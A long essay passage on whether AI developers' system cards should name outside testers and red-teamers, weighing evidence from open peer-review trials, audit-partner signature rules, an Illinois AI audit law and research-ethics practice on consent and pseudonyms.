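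*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial on 125 consecutive papers at the medical journal *BMJ*. Each paper had two reviewers, one of whom was randomly chosen to be named to the paper's authors. Two editors, who did not know which reviewer had been named, scored each review out of 5 on qualities such as how well it dealt with the paper's methods. Named reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous reviewers 3.06. Both groups spent about the same time reviewing.

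Naming reviewers made recruitment harder. Of the reviewers first invited, 35% declined if the journal wanted to reveal their names, compared with 23% of the others. The true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 24 percentage points. Only nine of the 44 who declined in the named group said they did so mainly because they opposed open review in principle.

The *British Journal of Psychiatry* published a similar trial in 2000. Of the 322 reviewers it asked to take part, 245 agreed. Over 18 months, the journal randomly made each review signed or unsigned, so one reviewer could write both kinds. Signed reviews were slightly more courteous and scored 3.35 for quality, compared with 3.14 for unsigned ones. Both journals had decided in advance that a quality gap smaller than 0.4 would not matter to an editor, so even this improvement was minor.

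The difference in recommendations was much larger. Reviewers who signed recommended rejecting 18% of papers, while those who did not sign recommended rejecting 33%. Some people are evidently more lenient when they have to sign. But the trial cannot show whether signing made reviewers too lenient or anonymity made them too harsh, because nobody knew how many of the papers deserved rejection.

*Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) reports the trial most similar to naming testers in a system card. *BMJ* reviewers already routinely signed the reviews that authors received. In the trial, about half of 471 reviewers were told that their signed reviews might also appear on the journal's website. Similarly, a developer already knows who its testers are, so naming them in a card only reveals their identities to the public.

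Reviewers who knew their reviews might be published took 25 minutes longer, but the quality of their reviews was not noticeably different. They recommended acceptance slightly more often, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

| | *BMJ*, 1999 | *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | *BMJ*, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differed between the groups | Whether authors would learn the reviewer's name | Whether authors would learn the reviewer's name | Whether the public might see the signed review |
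| Reviews scored by editors | 226 | 358 | 471 |
| Quality out of 5, more open v less open | 3.09 v 3.06 | 3.35 v 3.14 | 3.40 v 3.36 |
| Extra time when more open | No significant difference | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Recommendation, more open v less open | Publish: 56% v 51% (not significant) | Reject: 18% v 33% | Accept: 62% v 57% (not significant) |
| Refusals | 35% v 23% | 24% refused or did not reply, before random assignment | 55% declined, before learning their group |

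The 2010 trial was a weak test of how publicity affects reviewers. The *BMJ* posted reviews only for papers it accepted, 22% of the papers in that group, so most reviewers could expect their reviews to stay off the website. A tester named in a system card would be certain to have their name published.

The 55% refusal rate doesn't measure fear of publicity. Reviewers declined before they knew which group they were in, and most of the first-choice reviewers who declined were too busy or never replied. Nobody dropped out after hearing about the website. However, van Rooyen and colleagues suspect that people who disliked the idea of publication had already stayed away. If so, the trial only tested reviewers whom naming was unlikely to affect.

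Later reviews have not changed this conclusion much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review from 2016, included seven randomised trials of open review, but only one in which the public might see reviewers' names. *The academic impact of Open Science*, from 2025, describes the effects of open review on quality as generally neutral to positive. *The present and future of peer review* cautions that participants in such trials know they are in an experiment and may not be typical.

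A more basic weakness of all three trials is that their quality scores show how thorough and constructive a review is, but a thorough review can still be wrong. Van Rooyen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that came closer to measuring accuracy, in which 221 reviewers commented on the same paper. Those who would be named were no better at finding its errors. A red-teamer's job is to find faults, so this result may be more relevant to red-teaming than any of the quality scores.

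### Reviewers who can choose

In these trials, the journals decided which participating reviewers to name. Five journals owned by the publisher Elsevier instead published the reviews of accepted papers and let each reviewer decide whether to put her name on hers.

*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) analysed 18,525 reviews from before and during this experiment. Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to be named. The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, but it was already falling and fell at comparable journals too, so publishing the reviews was probably not the cause. Most reviewers seem to have tolerated publication as long as they could stay anonymous.

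The few reviewers who chose to be named gave much more favourable recommendations than the rest. Bravo and colleagues think this is because reviewers chose after finishing their reviews, and those who had been positive were happier for the authors to know their names.

The same could happen in a system card if a developer waits until the scores are known to ask its testers about naming. Readers would see names beside the favorable findings and "an expert" beside the unfavorable ones, and might wrongly conclude that the better experts were reassured. Asking before the testing starts would avoid most of this, because the testers would not yet know the findings.

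The timing may also help explain why so few people signed. About three-quarters of the psychiatry journal's reviewers agreed to a trial in which they might have to sign, but that journal asked them in advance and would show their names only to authors. Developers might therefore get more than 8% of people to agree.

### Auditors who sign

A listed company has to pay an outside accounting firm to check its accounts. An engagement partner leads the audit team and is responsible for the firm's opinion on whether the accounts are reliable. For a long time, readers in many countries saw only the firm's name, much as readers of a system card now see only "METR" or "Gray Swan".

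Britain began requiring the audit partner to sign the audit report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Under section 505 of the Companies Act, reproduced by Better Regulation, every published copy must name both the person who signed it and the firm.

The Act lets a company leave the names out if it has reasonable grounds to think that printing them would create a serious risk of violence or intimidation. The company must then pass a resolution and notify the government, and the published report must say that it has done both, so readers know that it has withheld a name because of this risk. System cards don't tell readers when a name has been withheld for this reason.

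In the United States, audit partners still sign only the firm's name. Since January 31, 2017, the firm has had to disclose the partner's name on a separate form filed with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator. The form was a compromise, because the PCAOB had considered requiring personal signatures in 2009. A group representing large investors supported signatures, but accounting firms argued that partners were already accountable and that signing would expose them to lawsuits and make audits more expensive.

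The accounting researcher Chan Li has helped study both rules. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared British companies before and after the signature requirement with similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. Their results generally suggest that audits improved. According to the summary in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, abnormal accruals fell and companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before cash changes hands, and unusually large ones can suggest that managers are manipulating profits. Audit fees also rose significantly.

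The American results were weaker. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, first compared the same companies before and after the rule and found apparent improvements, including lower abnormal accruals. They then checked whether companies the rule should not have affected had changed in the same way. One group of these companies had already named their audit partners in published material from shareholder meetings, and another had received their audit reports just before the rule took effect.

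Compared with these two groups, companies subject to the rule showed no significant change on eight of nine measures of audit quality. The exception was that they became quicker to record bad news in their earnings. Their audit fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already identified their partners, but not significantly relative to the other group. A third comparison, with British companies, showed no significant effect on quality or fees.

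The sample was probably large enough to detect an effect as big as the British one. In Britain, abnormal accruals fell by 0.041 relative to the comparison companies, on a scale adjusted for company size. For the American companies that had not previously identified their partners, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. An American partner's name appears on a form that few people may read, so she misses any psychological effect of signing the report herself. American partners also already faced more lawsuits and closer supervision, which may have left less room for improvement. The study covers only the rule's first year, so it could have missed slower effects.

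A signature alone doesn't seem to explain the British improvement, however. Dutch partners also had to start signing their reports, and *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues) found no substantial change in quality. The British rule came in during the financial crisis, which may have mattered. The comparison companies went through the crisis too, but it may have affected them differently.

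Investors have shown little interest in the names of American audit partners. According to *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), researchers found no significant market reaction when the forms naming them came out. Names seem to matter more when people can connect them to other information. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, people were less willing to invest in a company if its audit partner had another client that had to correct its accounts.

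Australia has required audit partners to be named since the 1970s. Researchers used the names to look for ties between partners and the company committees that oversee audits, and found that audit quality was lower where such ties existed, CPA Practice Advisor reports. The names helped here because they let outsiders find conflicts of interest, whether or not the partners worked any differently.

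### What carries over to AI testers

Evidence from peer review and auditing suggests that naming people leads them to do somewhat more work, but not reliably better work. Reviewers took about 25 minutes longer in two of the three trials, and audit fees rose in Britain and perhaps in the United States. Extra time might help a red-teamer more than a reviewer, because each additional attack is another chance to find a failure, but a developer could also pay for another 25 minutes of testing without naming anyone.

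The effect on candour is harder to apply to AI testing. Named reviewers were clearly milder in the psychiatry trial, as we would expect if experts speak more frankly without their names. But a reviewer has a particular reason to be mild, because the author she criticises may later review her next paper or help decide her grant. An AI tester is judging a product, and its maker knows her name whether or not the system card includes it.

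Printing an evaluator's name also lets colleagues and strangers see who gave the score. She might even rate the danger higher than she would anonymously, for fear of being blamed if somebody later misused the model. Her score would then be more cautious but not necessarily more accurate.

Members of a panel can also influence one another. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) studied reviewers at a 2022 AI conference, who are probably more like AI testers than medical reviewers are. The reviewers could see one another's names in a random half of the discussions, but the authors whose papers they reviewed never learned those names.

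When reviewers could see each other's names, final decisions were closer to the senior reviewers' scores. Politeness was about the same either way, and reviewers slightly preferred to be anonymous. About 7% of those surveyed said they had experienced dishonest behaviour, at that conference or elsewhere, because reviewers knew each other's identities. A developer could apply the finding about senior reviewers by collecting each expert's score before the panel meets, without first deciding whom to name in the card. Otherwise, a junior chemist might raise her score from 0 to 3 to match a famous colleague's.

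The evidence on willingness to take part applies more directly to external evaluators. At the *BMJ*'s refusal rates, a developer that wanted three chemists would need to invite about four if they could stay anonymous and between four and five if it planned to name them. That difference is small unless very few people work in the field.

Who drops out also matters. The psychiatry journal lost little, because the reviewers who refused to join its trial wrote worse reviews on average. In weapons research, the people who refuse might be government scientists with rare experience, and losing one of them could outweigh the benefit of publishing names.

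The *BMJ*'s experience suggests that open review rarely causes quarrels between colleagues. The journal asked authors and reviewers to report any harm from open review, and received one report in nearly five years. But general medicine is a large field where reviewers and authors may never meet, while experts on nerve agents are more likely to know one another. Medical reviewers also rarely have to worry that a stranger will want to get weapons knowledge from them.

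The main difference between audit partners and AI testers is that readers can infer more from an audit partner's name. Audit partners have licences, regulators can penalise them, and investors can sue them. Their names on the American forms also let anyone look up which other listed companies they audit. An AI tester has no licence to lose, and there is no register of her earlier judgments.

If American audit partners didn't improve when named because they were already under so much pressure, naming might do more to improve the work of AI testers, who are under much less. No study of auditors can settle this, because all auditors already work under some system of supervision.

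Auditing also offers a compromise, since the rules in both countries require naming only the partner responsible for the opinion and leave the rest of the team anonymous. The nearest equivalent in a system card would be to name only the person who led an evaluation at METR or Gray Swan.

### Who has to be identified in Illinois

Illinois will soon require audits of AI developers themselves. Its 2026 frontier AI law, SB 315, followed laws in California and New York and is the only one of the three to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

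The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor's report to include "a list of the personnel involved in the audit" and the signature of the lead auditor, who certifies the results. The report must also disclose any conflicts of interest those personnel have. The Act does not define "list", so an auditor might try to give job titles instead of names, but that would make the conflicts almost impossible to check.

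The Act does not explicitly require the report to name the auditing firm, although it would be strange to publish a signed report without naming it. System cards usually do the reverse, naming organisations but not individuals.

The public may not see every name. The developer has to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but can redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. That list doesn't include an auditor's safety, so to withhold the name of a weapons expert who had received threats, the developer would have to argue that naming her endangered public safety. British law explicitly covers threats to an auditor. The developer would also have to describe and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allowed.

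An auditor's signature will also provide less assurance under Illinois's AI safety law than it does in financial auditing. The developer pays the fines, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor must follow accepted standards and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the Act creates no licence that an auditor could lose for a careless report.

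None of this will identify most of the people who test models. The audit checks whether the developer has followed the law, for example by publishing a safety framework and sticking to it. The developer only has to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in the testing, much as in California. The list of audit personnel would therefore include a lawyer who checks that summary, but the chemist whose work it describes could remain "a third" expert unless the auditor hired her to help with the audit.

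## Credit, and the danger that a name reads as an endorsement

Most arguments for naming testers concern readers, who can use a name to check an expert's record or look for conflicts of interest. Testers also have a separate claim to credit. A chemist whose work a system card describes might want her name in it even if no reader needs it. She can decline the credit, but readers may still want to know who judged the model.

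Ngawang, who urged McGranahan to print the Tibetan veterans' names, was making this kind of claim for other people. She and her husband Tachen often suggested older men for McGranahan to visit, many of whom had never given an interview. In her essay for American Ethnologist, McGranahan explains that people made requests like Ngawang's because they wanted the veterans to be honoured and recognised for what they had contributed, not out of ego.

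Credit and credibility were both reasons to name the veterans, since Tibetan readers also judged the book by whose names were in it. In AI testing, sometimes only one of these reasons applies. A developer can rerun a jailbreak to check that it works, so readers have little need to know who found it, but the person who thought of the attack has just as strong a claim to credit. Readers may want to know which chemist gave the score of 0, but she may not want the credit.

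The anthropologist Sara Shneiderman treats naming as a form of recognition in *Collapsing Distance* (2021), from the same American Ethnologist collection. She worked with the Thangmi, an Indigenous community in Nepal and India. When she suggested leaving the shaman Rana Bahadur's name out of her account of his ritual recitations, their work together almost broke down. Days later, he explained that removing his name would be like injuring his body, because the knowledge was part of him. Most of the other Thangmi she worked with also asked her to name them. Tek Raj, a radio host, was puzzled that she asked, since their conversation had already aired.

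Few testers would feel that way about a jailbreak. Tek Raj's reaction fits their situation better, because some have already talked publicly about their work, and an anonymous mention in a card would separate that work from what they said about it.

### What a tester gains

One benefit of being named is that testers have a record to show employers and clients. The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) publicised that Andrew White, a chemical engineer there, had "privileged access" to GPT-4 as a paid red-teamer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did the same for Heather Frase, who had tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals. The security firm ControlPlane advertises that its employee Torin van den Bulk tested four OpenAI products, and adds that OpenAI's system cards acknowledge all of this testing. A sceptical client can look for his name in the cards. Someone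 who tested GPT-6 Astra couldn't offer clients that check, because its card has no list of testers.

A private letter from the developer might serve almost as well for a job application. It would do less for recognition, which has to come from other people. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it, and reviews earlier research on AI ethics work inside companies. According to that earlier research, colleagues often treat the work as a low-status chore, managers overlook it, and it rarely helps anyone's career.

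Those studies are mostly about employees. Outside testers may be even less visible, because they often can't discuss their work. When OpenAI (2023) invited experts to join its red-teaming network, it promised to pay them but warned that projects often require non-disclosure agreements or stay confidential indefinitely. Members could still publish their own research. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on red-teamers' mental health, lists insecure contracts and a lack of open discussion, possibly due to such agreements, among the obstacles to making red-teaming safer. A credit in a system card matters more to testers who work under these terms.

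Credit can also give a tester standing to speak. Soon after GPT-4 came out, Marketplace interviewed Aviv Ovadya for *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*. He argued that testers should look beyond the model to its effects on public institutions and trust. The Financial Times (2023) spoke to several of his fellow red-teamers. José Hernández-Orallo worried about what GPT-4 might do with internet access. Roya Pakzad tested it in English and Farsi and reported that even later versions showed overt stereotypes about marginalised communities. Frase used the attention to call for a public register of incidents involving language models.

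All four could have criticised GPT-4 without testing it, but their work as testers gave reporters a particular reason to ask them. A published list also lets journalists confirm that someone was a tester without relying on the company's press office.

In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz recalls spending two months in 2022 testing an early version of GPT-4 for 80 hours a week without pay. He told OpenAI that he supported the model's release, but that the company was nowhere near having it under control. He then took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. Another red-teamer he had consulted told the company that Labenz was talking to outsiders, and OpenAI removed Labenz from the team.

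Labenz kept most of this to himself until November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He says he had not wanted to popularise criminal uses of the model and had worried about damaging his relationship with the company. This is only his account, but it suggests that under any system of credit, testers should keep credit for their work even if they later fall out with the developer. Otherwise the developer could use the list of names to reward loyalty.

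### How other fields give credit

When software companies publish a notice about a security fix, they commonly use it to thank the person who found the flaw. Apple credits some finders by full name, some by online handle and some as "an anonymous researcher". The standard format for entries in CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, has an optional credits field, which can distinguish the person who found a flaw from the person who reported it. Finders can therefore build a public record of the flaws they have found.

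This is probably the best model for crediting jailbreaks. The credit is for a particular piece of work, and the company can usually wait to publish it until the flaw is no longer dangerous. But a notice about a flaw credits only people who find one, even though a red-teamer who spends 70 hours failing to get past the safeguards has also produced useful evidence.

Some AI benchmark projects go further and make contributors co-authors. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of very difficult academic questions, with the help of nearly 1,000 experts. They offered co-authorship to people whose questions they accepted. An academic may value a publication credit more than a modest fee.

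Medical journals have stricter requirements for authorship. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), reserves it for people who meet all four of its criteria: contributing substantially to the research, helping to draft or critically revise the paper, approving the final version, and agreeing to be accountable for the whole work. Someone who supplied one exam question might not meet even the requirement for a substantial contribution, and a red-teamer who never saw the draft of a system card would fail at least the drafting and approval requirements. The committee recommends acknowledging such people and specifying their contributions, with phrases such as "collected data" or "critically reviewed the study proposal".

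The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* suggests that journals could describe contributions with the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of 14 roles. These include "investigation" and "validation", which would cover much of what testers do.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) similarly credits the company's staff under dozens of headings, from "Distributed training infrastructure" to "Training run babysitting". It lists the 25 outside testers together at the end, without showing who tested what.

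A single list of names gives equal credit for very different amounts of work. OpenAI told applicants to its red-teaming network that they might contribute as little as five hours in a year, while Labenz worked on GPT-4 full-time and more. He thought only about half of the roughly 30 people on his team were really engaged.

### Getting the credit right

Developers sometimes leave contributors out by mistake. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and revised it two days later to note that CAIS had contributed to one of its virology tests. The card now attributes the test to both SecureBio and CAIS. The revision did not change the reported scores, which were 0.56 for Mythos 5 and an average of 0.221 for human experts. Few readers would interpret the result differently if they knew CAIS had helped build the test, so the revision mainly served to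 credit CAIS.

The correction shows that a developer can fix credit quickly, even in a card of more than 300 pages. But CAIS is a well-known organisation that could easily spot its own absence. Similarly, Tahal Thami, an Indigenous rights activist, read all of Shneiderman's book on the Thangmi and pointed out that the index omitted some of the conversations in which he appeared. He could catch the mistake because she had used his real name. If a developer credited one virologist's finding to "an expert" but meant someone else, probably only those two people would notice.

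A vague credit can also expose people to some of the risk of being named without giving them any recognition. In the same card, Anthropic describes an earlier crop-disease exercise, similar to the one in its September card, and says the specialists included two world-leading experts, one on resistance to rice blast and one on the fungus that causes it. Two of the three teams of generalists, working with a language model, outperformed all three specialist teams. Plant pathologists could probably guess who the two experts were and learn that generalists had beaten them. A vaguer description would have protected the experts better, and naming them with their agreement would at least have acknowledged their help.

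### Bruckman's levels of disguise

The computer scientist Amy Bruckman faced a similar problem in the 1990s and 2000s when she studied people who made things online. Researchers had learned to disguise the people they studied, but many internet users were writing stories or making art and deserved credit for it. In *Studying the Amateur Artist*, she suggests thinking of internet users as amateur artists as well as human subjects, and sets out four levels of disguise. The table adds a rough equivalent for system cards, using an invented tester, Marta Quillhaven.

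| Level | What the researcher does | A similar treatment in a system card |
|---|---|---|
| None | Uses a real name or handle with permission, and omits harmful details | "Marta Quillhaven, a virologist" |
| Light | Names the online group but changes people's names; may quote them exactly | "A virologist at Calder Assessments" |
| Moderate | Combines features of light and heavy disguise | "A virologist at an outside firm" |
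| Heavy | Hides the group, avoids quotations that a search could trace, and may add false details | "An outside expert", with her comments reworded |

If the disguise is light, members of the group may recognise one another, and an outsider could probably identify people with a little investigation. Heavy disguise would probably stop even someone who was trying to identify them, but developers can't disguise people quite that heavily, because a system card shouldn't contain false details.

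Under Bruckman's scheme, a researcher who names an artist should leave out anything that would harm him, such as the fact that he has few friends and rarely leaves the house, even if it would help readers understand his work. She can include it if she disguises him heavily. A developer that names its testers might likewise leave out awkward but useful facts, such as that one of them had never used a language model before and struggled to get good answers. It could avoid some of this by listing its testers in one place and describing their difficulties in another without names, much as McGranahan did with the veterans.

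Bruckman, Luther and Fiesler (2016), in *When Should We Use Real Names in Published Accounts of Internet Research?*, argue that withholding credit can itself be harmful. Their main example is Luis Castanon, who organised group animation projects on the website Newgrounds and became so well known there that the site hired him. They think it would have been unethical to give him a false name when writing about his achievements. Of the 17 people in that study of creative leadership, 16 chose to appear under their real names.

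By contrast, only 8.1% of the journal reviewers who could choose whether to sign did so. The studies differ in many ways, and 17 people is a small sample. But the gap may exist because the animators were taking credit for things they had made, while the reviewers were signing criticism of other people's work. If so, red-teamers who devise clever attacks may want credit more often than experts who score a model's answers.

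The consent form that Bruckman and colleagues use for most of their studies has an optional box for people who want to be named, with a warning that the researchers will not name a person if the report contains anything that might embarrass them. The researchers accept that this sometimes means overruling someone's wishes, which they find uncomfortable. A developer has less excuse for overruling a tester who wants to be named, because it could be protecting itself from embarrassment.

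### Credit under a handle

Some people want credit but not under their legal names. Bruckman and colleagues found that many fan fiction writers would not give researchers their real names even in confidence. But the same writers cared about recognition from other fans, and some had become famous in their communities under a handle. The researchers therefore began asking participants what name to use for them. One participant had testified about copyright before the US Congress under her real name but kept publishing her creative work under a handle, because other fans knew her by it.

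Replacing a handle with a new pseudonym takes this credit away. For *What's in a (pseudo)name?*, Gerrard (2020) interviewed 22 adult fans of teenage television dramas, most of whom used pseudonyms online to avoid ridicule. Her ethics board had asked her to decide about anonymity before she began, and she replaced each handle with a second pseudonym that the fan chose. She later learned how hard some fans worked on their accounts; one called it a "full-time job". If she could have decided then, she might have identified some of them.

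A persistent handle could suit red-teamers who attack safeguards. Suppose "capsid_crow" gets past the safeguards of models from three developers, and each developer credits her under that handle. Readers can then see that the same person succeeded against all three, and she can privately prove to an employer that the handle is hers. The developers have checked that the attacks work, so nobody has to take her skill on trust.

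Handles are less useful for an expert's opinion. Readers would have to take the developer's word that capsid_crow is a virologist, and every qualification the developer adds makes her easier to identify. Her handle also links everything she has done under it, which is risky now that language models can cheaply work out who is behind an account. Even a quotation can give her away. In one of Bruckman's studies, players of an online game appeared in a paper under new pseudonyms, but anyone who searched for their exact words would have found the game's public log, which showed their usual pseudonyms. Bruckman had to take the log down. A developer that prints a red-teamer's prompt word for word could expose her in the same way if she has also posted it elsewhere.

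### When thanks look like approval

The main objection to lists of names is that they can make a product look safer than its testers think it is. A reader who sees 25 academics and researchers thanked in a document about a new model may assume they were satisfied with the model, even though some of them might have told the company not to release it.

Before listing its GPT-4V testers by name, OpenAI states that taking part is "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAI's policies". The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises editors to require written permission from everyone named in a paper's acknowledgements, because being thanked may imply that a person endorses the study's data and conclusions.

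Asking a tester's permission lets her refuse to be named, but it doesn't tell readers on what terms she agreed. Developers can easily add a notice to inform readers, which alone would give her no say. But permission doesn't mean much unless she has seen what the card says about the tests she worked on, which the ICMJE rule on acknowledgements doesn't require.

OpenAI's notice is better than nothing, but it covers the company's plans and policies, not whether the testers agree with the company's account of what they found. It also doesn't accompany the names when they are repeated elsewhere, for example in an employer's press release. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI does want outside testers to make its results more credible. This is consistent with the notice, because someone can trust a test without approving of the product. But readers can only make that distinction if they know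 what the test was, which they can't learn from a list of names.

Ovadya publicly called for more thorough testing in March 2023, and his name appears on the list of GPT-4V testers from later that year. Someone who read only the list would not know that he had criticised the testing of GPT-4, or how many of the 25 people on it, if any, had opposed the release.

A tester who opposes the release could ask the developer to leave her name off the card to avoid seeming to endorse the model, but this can make the list look more like an endorsement. Suppose that ten people test a model, and six support its release while four oppose it. If all ten are named, 60% of the names belong to supporters. If three of the opponents decline to be named, six of the seven remaining names, or 86%, belong to supporters.

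Vulnerability notices largely avoid this problem. When a company thanks someone for finding a flaw in its web browser, nobody concludes that she thinks the browser is safe, because readers can see that she was credited for finding something wrong with it.

### A sentence for each tester

Developers could get a similar effect by stating what each person tested and concluded. The table shows how much difference this makes, again with an invented tester and findings.

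| What the card prints | What the tester gets credit for | What readers might wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| "We thank Marta Quillhaven." | Taking part | That she approves of the model |
| The same, with a notice that taking part is not an endorsement | Taking part | That she had no serious objections |
| "Marta Quillhaven spent 40 hours testing whether the model helps with growing viruses." | A particular piece of work | That she found nothing worrying |
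| "She got no useful help. She did not test other biological tasks or assess whether the model was safe to release." | Her work and her judgement | Much less |

The last version also has room for mixed views. One sentence would be enough to report that Labenz supported GPT-4's release but did not think OpenAI had it under control. Readers would miss his doubt about control if the card only listed his name, and would miss both views if it left him out.

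Including every red-teamer's statement would add little length to a card that already runs to hundreds of pages. OpenAI used more than 100 red-teamers for GPT-4o. At 25 words each, their statements would come to about 2,500 words, or roughly five pages. Testers who did similar work could share a statement, and a description of the group would be enough for crowd workers who compare thousands of answers.

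A more serious problem is that a detailed statement can be a better advertisement than a list. A marketing department would gladly quote "A leading virologist got no useful help from the model" and would probably drop the sentence about what she did not test. She should therefore approve the exact wording, including the limits, wherever the developer uses it.

Detailed statements also connect a person to a finding, which a list of names does not. Some testers would accept being named in the acknowledgements but not beside a judgement about nerve agents. For them, the developer could print the list of names with the usual notice and give the conclusions separately, attributed by role. Readers would then know that the group included critics, but not who they were.

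## When consented naming is safe and useful

Consented naming means naming a person who has freely agreed to it, knowing what the card will say about her and what the consequences may be. A tester might agree to be thanked by name but refuse to have her name printed beside a judgement about nerve agents. A developer that recorded only "yes" would misrepresent her.

### What makes a yes valid

The Government of Canada's *TCPS 2 (2022)*, an ethics policy for research with people, requires consent to be free, informed and ongoing. Most expert testers contribute to a study rather than serve as its subjects, so such a policy would rarely bind an AI developer. It is still a useful guide because testers, like research participants, often deal with someone who has more money and information than they do.

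A tester needs to read both the sentence that names her and the passage around it to know what she is agreeing to. If she signs a contract with a naming clause before testing, she can't know much about the text her name will appear in, because nobody knows yet what she will find. She might be happy to appear beside "got no useful help from the model", but unhappy if that sentence sits in a paragraph concluding that the model is safe to release.

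She also has to be free to refuse. Under the Canadian policy, people who withdraw from a study keep the payment already due to them and should suffer no disadvantage or reprisal. Researchers should judge pressure from the point of view of the person they are asking. She may feel bound to please someone with control over her money or career, even if nobody has threatened her.

Testers could easily feel pressure to agree to be named. OpenAI decides which members of its red-teaming network to contact for each project, so a chemist who refused to be named and then heard nothing for a year couldn't tell whether the company was punishing her or didn't need a chemist. A developer could promise in the contract that a tester's fee and future work don't depend on whether she agrees to be named, and could keep her answer from the staff who choose testers. This would reduce the worry, though probably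 not remove it.

Some companies require their evaluators to be identified. Forum AI has no anonymous raters in its pool of experts, so anyone who wants to stay anonymous has to turn the work down. That seems fair if they learn of the requirement before applying and have other work to choose from. Introducing it after they had come to rely on the income would be much less fair.

Finally, she has to understand that publication is permanent. The Canadian policy requires researchers to warn participants that withdrawing published results is impracticable, if not impossible. A developer can remove a name from a system card within days, but by then other people may have downloaded, archived or quoted the original. Her agreement covers only the card she has read. The next card may describe a more dangerous model, so the developer should ask again.

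### What people choose when researchers ask

Researchers often guess wrong about who wants anonymity. Weiss and McGranahan recall in American Ethnologist that when six anthropologists compared notes in 2021, they were surprised to find that the expectation of anonymity had often been their own. Some of the people they studied had been indifferent to it or had objected.

*The Anonymity of Research Participants* (Grinyer, 2002) describes a study in which the parents of 30 young adults with cancer wrote about their families' experiences. The researchers had promised anonymity, and the person transcribing the accounts gave everyone a pseudonym. Partway through, the researchers became uneasy about this and wrote to all the parents asking what they preferred. Only seven wanted pseudonyms, and about three-quarters wanted their real names used.

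Most of the requests for pseudonyms came from families whose son or daughter had survived. Five of the seven survivors' families asked for one, compared with two of the 23 bereaved families. Grinyer assumes that the survivors' families decided together. If so, people were much more likely to want anonymity when the story was also about somebody who had to live with the consequences.

Some parents changed their minds. One mother, Gabrielle, asked for pseudonyms but was upset when she saw the published article. She felt she had lost ownership of her words and betrayed the memory of her son Stephen, and she didn't show the article to anyone. The researchers restored both names in a later book. They then asked another bereaved parent to reconsider, and she telephoned the same day to switch to real names. They warned a third parent about embarrassing family details, but she still wanted her own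 name used. Grinyer concludes that researchers should show people their words in draft where possible, though even this may not prevent regrets.

Parents writing about a dying child have reasons to want names in print that few AI testers share. Grinyer also points out that no institution in her study had an interest in secrecy. The numbers show how unreliable an assumption about other people's wishes can be, but a developer can't use them to predict how many virologists would agree to be named.

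In *Exploring the Methodological Benefits and Challenges of Utilising a Photovoice Methodology*, eight people in recovery from drug or alcohol problems photographed their lives, and five of them did not want pseudonyms. They hoped to reduce stigma and said they would be proud to have their names on their work. The researchers withheld the names anyway, because participants might not have foreseen all the consequences, and acknowledged that this could be disempowering.

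Reviewers of scientific papers are closer to expert testers. *Converting Access Microbiology to an open research platform* reports a survey of 178 people about signing reviews that the journal would publish. Of these, 43% would always be happy to sign, 17% would always want anonymity, and 40% would sometimes want it. Early-career researchers differed little from established ones. Because many people's preference varies, there is good reason to ask about each review, or each system card, separately. People may be more cautious in practice than in surveys, since only 8.1% of reviewers at the five Elsevier journals signed when they had the choice.

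There is also an argument from principle for naming people who consent. Giordano and colleagues consider in *Confidentiality and autonomy* (2007) whether respect for autonomy should include a right to refuse anonymity, and what ethics boards would then have to do.

### Kaiser's second form

The health researcher Karen Kaiser began to rethink consent after interviewing women treated for breast cancer. Relias Media's *Avoid 'deductive' disclosures by revamping informed consent* describes one woman, whom Kaiser calls Rachel, who said she avoided her cancer centre's support group because she was a lesbian and didn't feel she fitted in. The centre could have learned from this, but Kaiser had promised to present her findings to its staff, and Rachel may have been its only openly lesbian patient. Changing her name would not have concealed her identity, so Kaiser left the information out.

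Kaiser's solution was to ask people again after the interview, when they know what they have said. Her second form, described in *An alternative approach to deductive disclosure* (2010), gives participants three options. They can let the researcher use everything, including their real name; leave out only the name, after being warned that readers may still recognise them; or alter or remove details, which they can specify.

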